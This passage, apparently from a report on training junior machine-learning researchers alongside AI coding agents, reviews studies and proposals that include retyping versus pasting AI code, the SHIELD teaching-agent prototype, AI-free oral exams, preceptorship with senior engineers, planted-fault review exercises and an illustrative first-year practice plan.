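This analysis was exploratory. Someone who reaches lesson 18 by pasting solutions is probably a weaker programmer than someone who gets there alone, so part of the 1.41 may reflect that difference in skill. Still, the result suggests that although retyping an AI's code teaches little, the effort can discourage people from asking for a solution at all.

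Lehmann and colleagues also ran a field study closer to machine learning, with 113 students in two graduate courses at a Dutch university. The courses began with basic Python and ended with simple machine-learning models. The team measured how closely each homework answer resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same question. A student who submitted code identical to ChatGPT's scored about 2 percentage points lower on each later question. When the team used only the variation caused by ChatGPT outages, the estimated drop was 6 points. Correct answers to short questions tend to look alike whoever writes them, so resemblance is only a rough sign of copying.

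Learners who ask for explanations work somewhat more slowly, since they write the code themselves. A research group can't block copying when a coding agent edits files directly, but it could give the agent read-only access to a new student's training code. The agent could then explain an error and point to the relevant line, but the student would have to make the change.

### Agents that teach while they work

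Many juniors will have to use agents for real work from the first month. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, ask how they could still pick up what developers used to learn by solving problems themselves. They use the term "knowledge debt" for the changes an agent has made that the developer doesn't fully understand. Their answer is a set of teaching agents that work beside the coding agent, following six principles:

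- Lessons concern the code or decision at hand.
- They draw on the coding agent's reasons for a change, including the alternatives it considered.
- They wait in a side panel until the developer wants them.
- They appear only when there is something worth learning.
- They match what the developer already knows.
- The system checks afterwards whether the developer has understood.

Mehra and colleagues built a prototype called SHIELD that works with Claude Code. Suppose a coding agent adds a warm-up to a training script, so that the learning rate starts low and rises over the first thousand steps. Under SHIELD, the agent would record the change, the reasons for it, the alternatives and its own confidence. A teaching agent would then look up "learning-rate warm-up" in a map of the concepts the junior has shown they know. If the concept was missing, SHIELD would queue a question, such as why training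 might fail without the warm-up. A wrong or partial answer would lead to a short lesson and another question, and SHIELD would update the map.

SHIELD should take little time because the junior only has to answer a few questions, but nobody has measured how long it takes or tested whether people learn from it. Mehra and colleagues, who work at Accenture, report promising feedback from coworkers and plan a study.

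A junior can ignore an optional queue, as most Maryland students ignored their tutor. SHIELD also teaches from the coding agent's account of its work. If the agent leaks test data into training without noticing, the leak will be missing from that account and the lesson will cover something else. The method may therefore be better at teaching juniors why a technique works than at teaching them to question the agent's work.

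Stricter designs make the learner think before using the AI's code. Mehra and colleagues mention "lead-and-reveal", in which the learner works through a problem before the AI shows its code, and "teach-back" gates, in which the learner must explain the code before using it. Both add time to every task, but the learner can't postpone them.

The AI companies offer simpler versions of the same idea. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 that asks guiding questions and gives hints, and Google added a similar mode to Gemini about a week later. Anthropic's Claude Code has a learning style in which the agent leaves small pieces of code for the user to write. This style is probably the most useful of the three for a junior researcher, because the agent still does the rest of the work at its usual speed. The user can switch off any of these modes at will.

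The closest thing to an evaluation of such modes is the trial in *One Click Away* of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning service Khan Academy. Pupils at 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy with Khanmigo set to coach them instead of giving answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) got their most encouraging results on a delayed test when pupils had an AI tutor and also had to practise until they got three answers in a row right. That gain was only marginally significant, but it suggests that a coaching mode needs to be combined with exercises that make learners deal with their mistakes.

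### Working without AI, and beside a senior colleague

The simplest way to make sure that people practise is to take the AI away for a while. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration took a similar approach to overreliance on autopilot, recommending that pilots use it less so that they could still fly when it failed.

A research group could have a new student build and train one small model without AI assistance. The model should be small because a full reimplementation might take weeks by hand, compared with a morning for an AI agent. The group would also need a way to make sure the student worked unaided.

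An exam without AI takes much less time and leaves learners free to practise as they like. Yao reports that a committee at MIT suggested in 2026 that courses could allow unlimited AI on assignments if their main assessment prohibits it. The Codeforces data are consistent with this idea but don't test it. Doctoral students sit few exams, but a supervisor could hold a monthly one-hour oral exam on the student's own project. The student would explain a training script without AI and predict what would happen if, say, the batch size doubled. This exam would only reveal gaps in the student's understanding, and the student would still have to close them.

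Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, two Microsoft executives, propose preceptorship, a term from nursing, where an experienced nurse supervises a new one caring for real patients. A senior engineer and a junior would direct coding agents together, and teaching the junior would be an explicit part of the senior's job. The junior might write the instructions, review the agent's changes and decide whether to accept them. The senior would ask for the junior's reasons and point out what the junior had missed. This would restore some of the contact with senior engineers that agents have removed, because the junior would again see how an expert decides that a result looks wrong.

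The main drawback is the time required of senior engineers. An engineer who spends four hours a week with each of three juniors gives up 12 hours, or 30% of a 40-hour week. A company may hesitate to commit that much time if the juniors can then leave for a competitor.

No trial has tested preceptorship with agents, but related evidence suggests that people add something software alone does not. *What's Old Is New* (2026) compared small-group tutorials with ordinary homework and weekly problem classes in a ten-week university probability course, and found that students in the tutorials learned more. The staff had advised the comparison group not to use AI for homework. Attendance at the ordinary classes was optional, so some of the benefit may have come from spending more time on the subject.

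In two trials with primary-school pupils, *Access is Not Enough* (2026) found that nearly half of those left alone with an AI reading tutor never used it, even in lessons set aside for it. Adding an adult whose job was to keep pupils engaged but not to teach them raised engagement by 71% to 80%, though pupils still used the tutor for only a few minutes a week. Doctoral students are more motivated than young children but also have more competing work.

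### Finding planted errors

Most of these methods teach people to produce research. Future reviewers also need practice at judging whether research is sound, and a group could provide this by planting faults in finished experiments. The junior would receive a study with its code, data and logs, and have an afternoon to decide whether to trust the result. An agent could insert the fault and rerun the experiment so that the scores were consistent with it. A senior researcher would check that the fault was realistic and discuss the junior's answer, which might take an hour.

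Airports train their security staff in a similar way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted them. This practice matters because people often miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later work by the same group, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses. A reviewer looking for a leaked test set may have the same problem, although reading code is a very different task from searching images.

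In programming, Victor-Alexandru Pădurean and colleagues built BugSpotter, which uses a language model to write faulty programs for students, who must find an input that exposes the fault. Students did about as well on these exercises as on instructor-written ones. This shows that AI can supply suitable exercises, but not that the students became better at debugging.

The method is still untested in machine-learning research. Its greatest weakness may be that agents tend to plant certain kinds of fault, so juniors could learn to spot only those. A group can reduce this risk by recording the real faults in its past projects and reusing them. These are also the mistakes its members are most likely to make again.

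### Learners with a deadline

These methods are all slower than letting an agent do the work. A student with a paper due on Friday will probably choose the agent, and that may be the right choice. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, argue that copying is the rational strategy for a doctoral student short of resources, unless the institution gives guidance. One instructor in the trial by Li and colleagues saw students use the AI tools more as assignment deadlines approached.

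Rewarding people for what they can do unaided has not been enough to prevent this. In the Turkish trial the exam counted towards pupils' grades, and those with GPT Base still asked for answers. Lehmann and colleagues paid participants one euro for each question they solved on the final test, and many still requested solutions without trying first. (In both trials, learners knew that they would soon have to manage without AI.)

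Part of the reason may be that learners don't notice that they learn less when they copy. Pupils with GPT Base did not believe that they had learned less. AI users in the German experiments rated their learning about 0.34 points higher on a five-point scale than others with the same improvement in test scores. Learners are not always wrong about this, as the Trio experiment showed, but the mismatch is a reason to give juniors short, frequent tests while they still have time to change how they work.

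Changing the tool seems to affect behaviour more reliably. Blocking copy and paste reduced requests for solutions without a rule against them. Yao also cites a study of 1.8 million prompts in which users who could see the cost of their AI use began guiding the model with detailed prompts instead of leaving it to search for a solution. A laboratory could show juniors the cost of each agent run, although this might mainly save money.

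Having a teacher assign the practice can also help. Only about 5% of students use learning software as much as its makers recommend, which education researchers call the "five-percent problem". Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on an AI maths tutor in Arizona for which teachers chose the problems. Half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week. That is little practice, and only 6% used the tutor for half an hour a week, but the short assigned exercises evidently reached many pupils who would not have used an optional tool.

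Unlike schoolteachers, supervisors set many of the deadlines themselves, so they can reserve certain hours for practice and leave those hours out of the project's schedule. They can also let a junior use agents freely before a conference deadline if the junior agrees to rebuild one important part of the project alone afterwards.

### An illustrative first year

The following plan illustrates how a machine-learning group could combine these methods. No group has tested it, and the hours are guesses.

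| Months | What the junior does | What AI does | Practice time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Studies a clean training script, then builds and trains a small model by hand | Explains ideas and errors, with read-only access to the code | 10 hours |
| 4–6 | Tunes a baseline for a real project, and writes down a likely cause before asking about any bug | Gives hints on bugs and writes routine code | 6 hours |
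| 7–9 | Directs agents with a senior colleague, and predicts each result before seeing it | Writes and runs most experiments | 4 hours |
| 10–12 | Leads a small project and reviews finished studies from other groups | Does whatever the junior delegates, except the final check | 4 hours |

Each month, the practice hours would include one planted fault and one oral exam, both without AI. The weekly hours for the four quarters sum to 24, so with 12 working weeks in each quarter, the junior would practise for 288 hours, or about seven full weeks a year. At two hours a week, a senior colleague would spend 96 hours on each junior. The plan starts with a finished script because beginners often learn well from worked examples, and it gives agents more of the work as the junior becomes able to check it.

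A department could test whether the restrictions are worthwhile by varying when students get full access to agents. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) did this with AI help on homework in a university course on mathematical proof. It randomly assigned 75 students to get the help after the first midterm exam and 78 after the second, and nobody could use AI in the exams. A department could likewise randomly assign new doctoral students to get full access in month 4 or month 7, and ask all of them to look for the same planted faults at the end of month 6. Many groups would have to share their planted faults and pool their results to include enough students.
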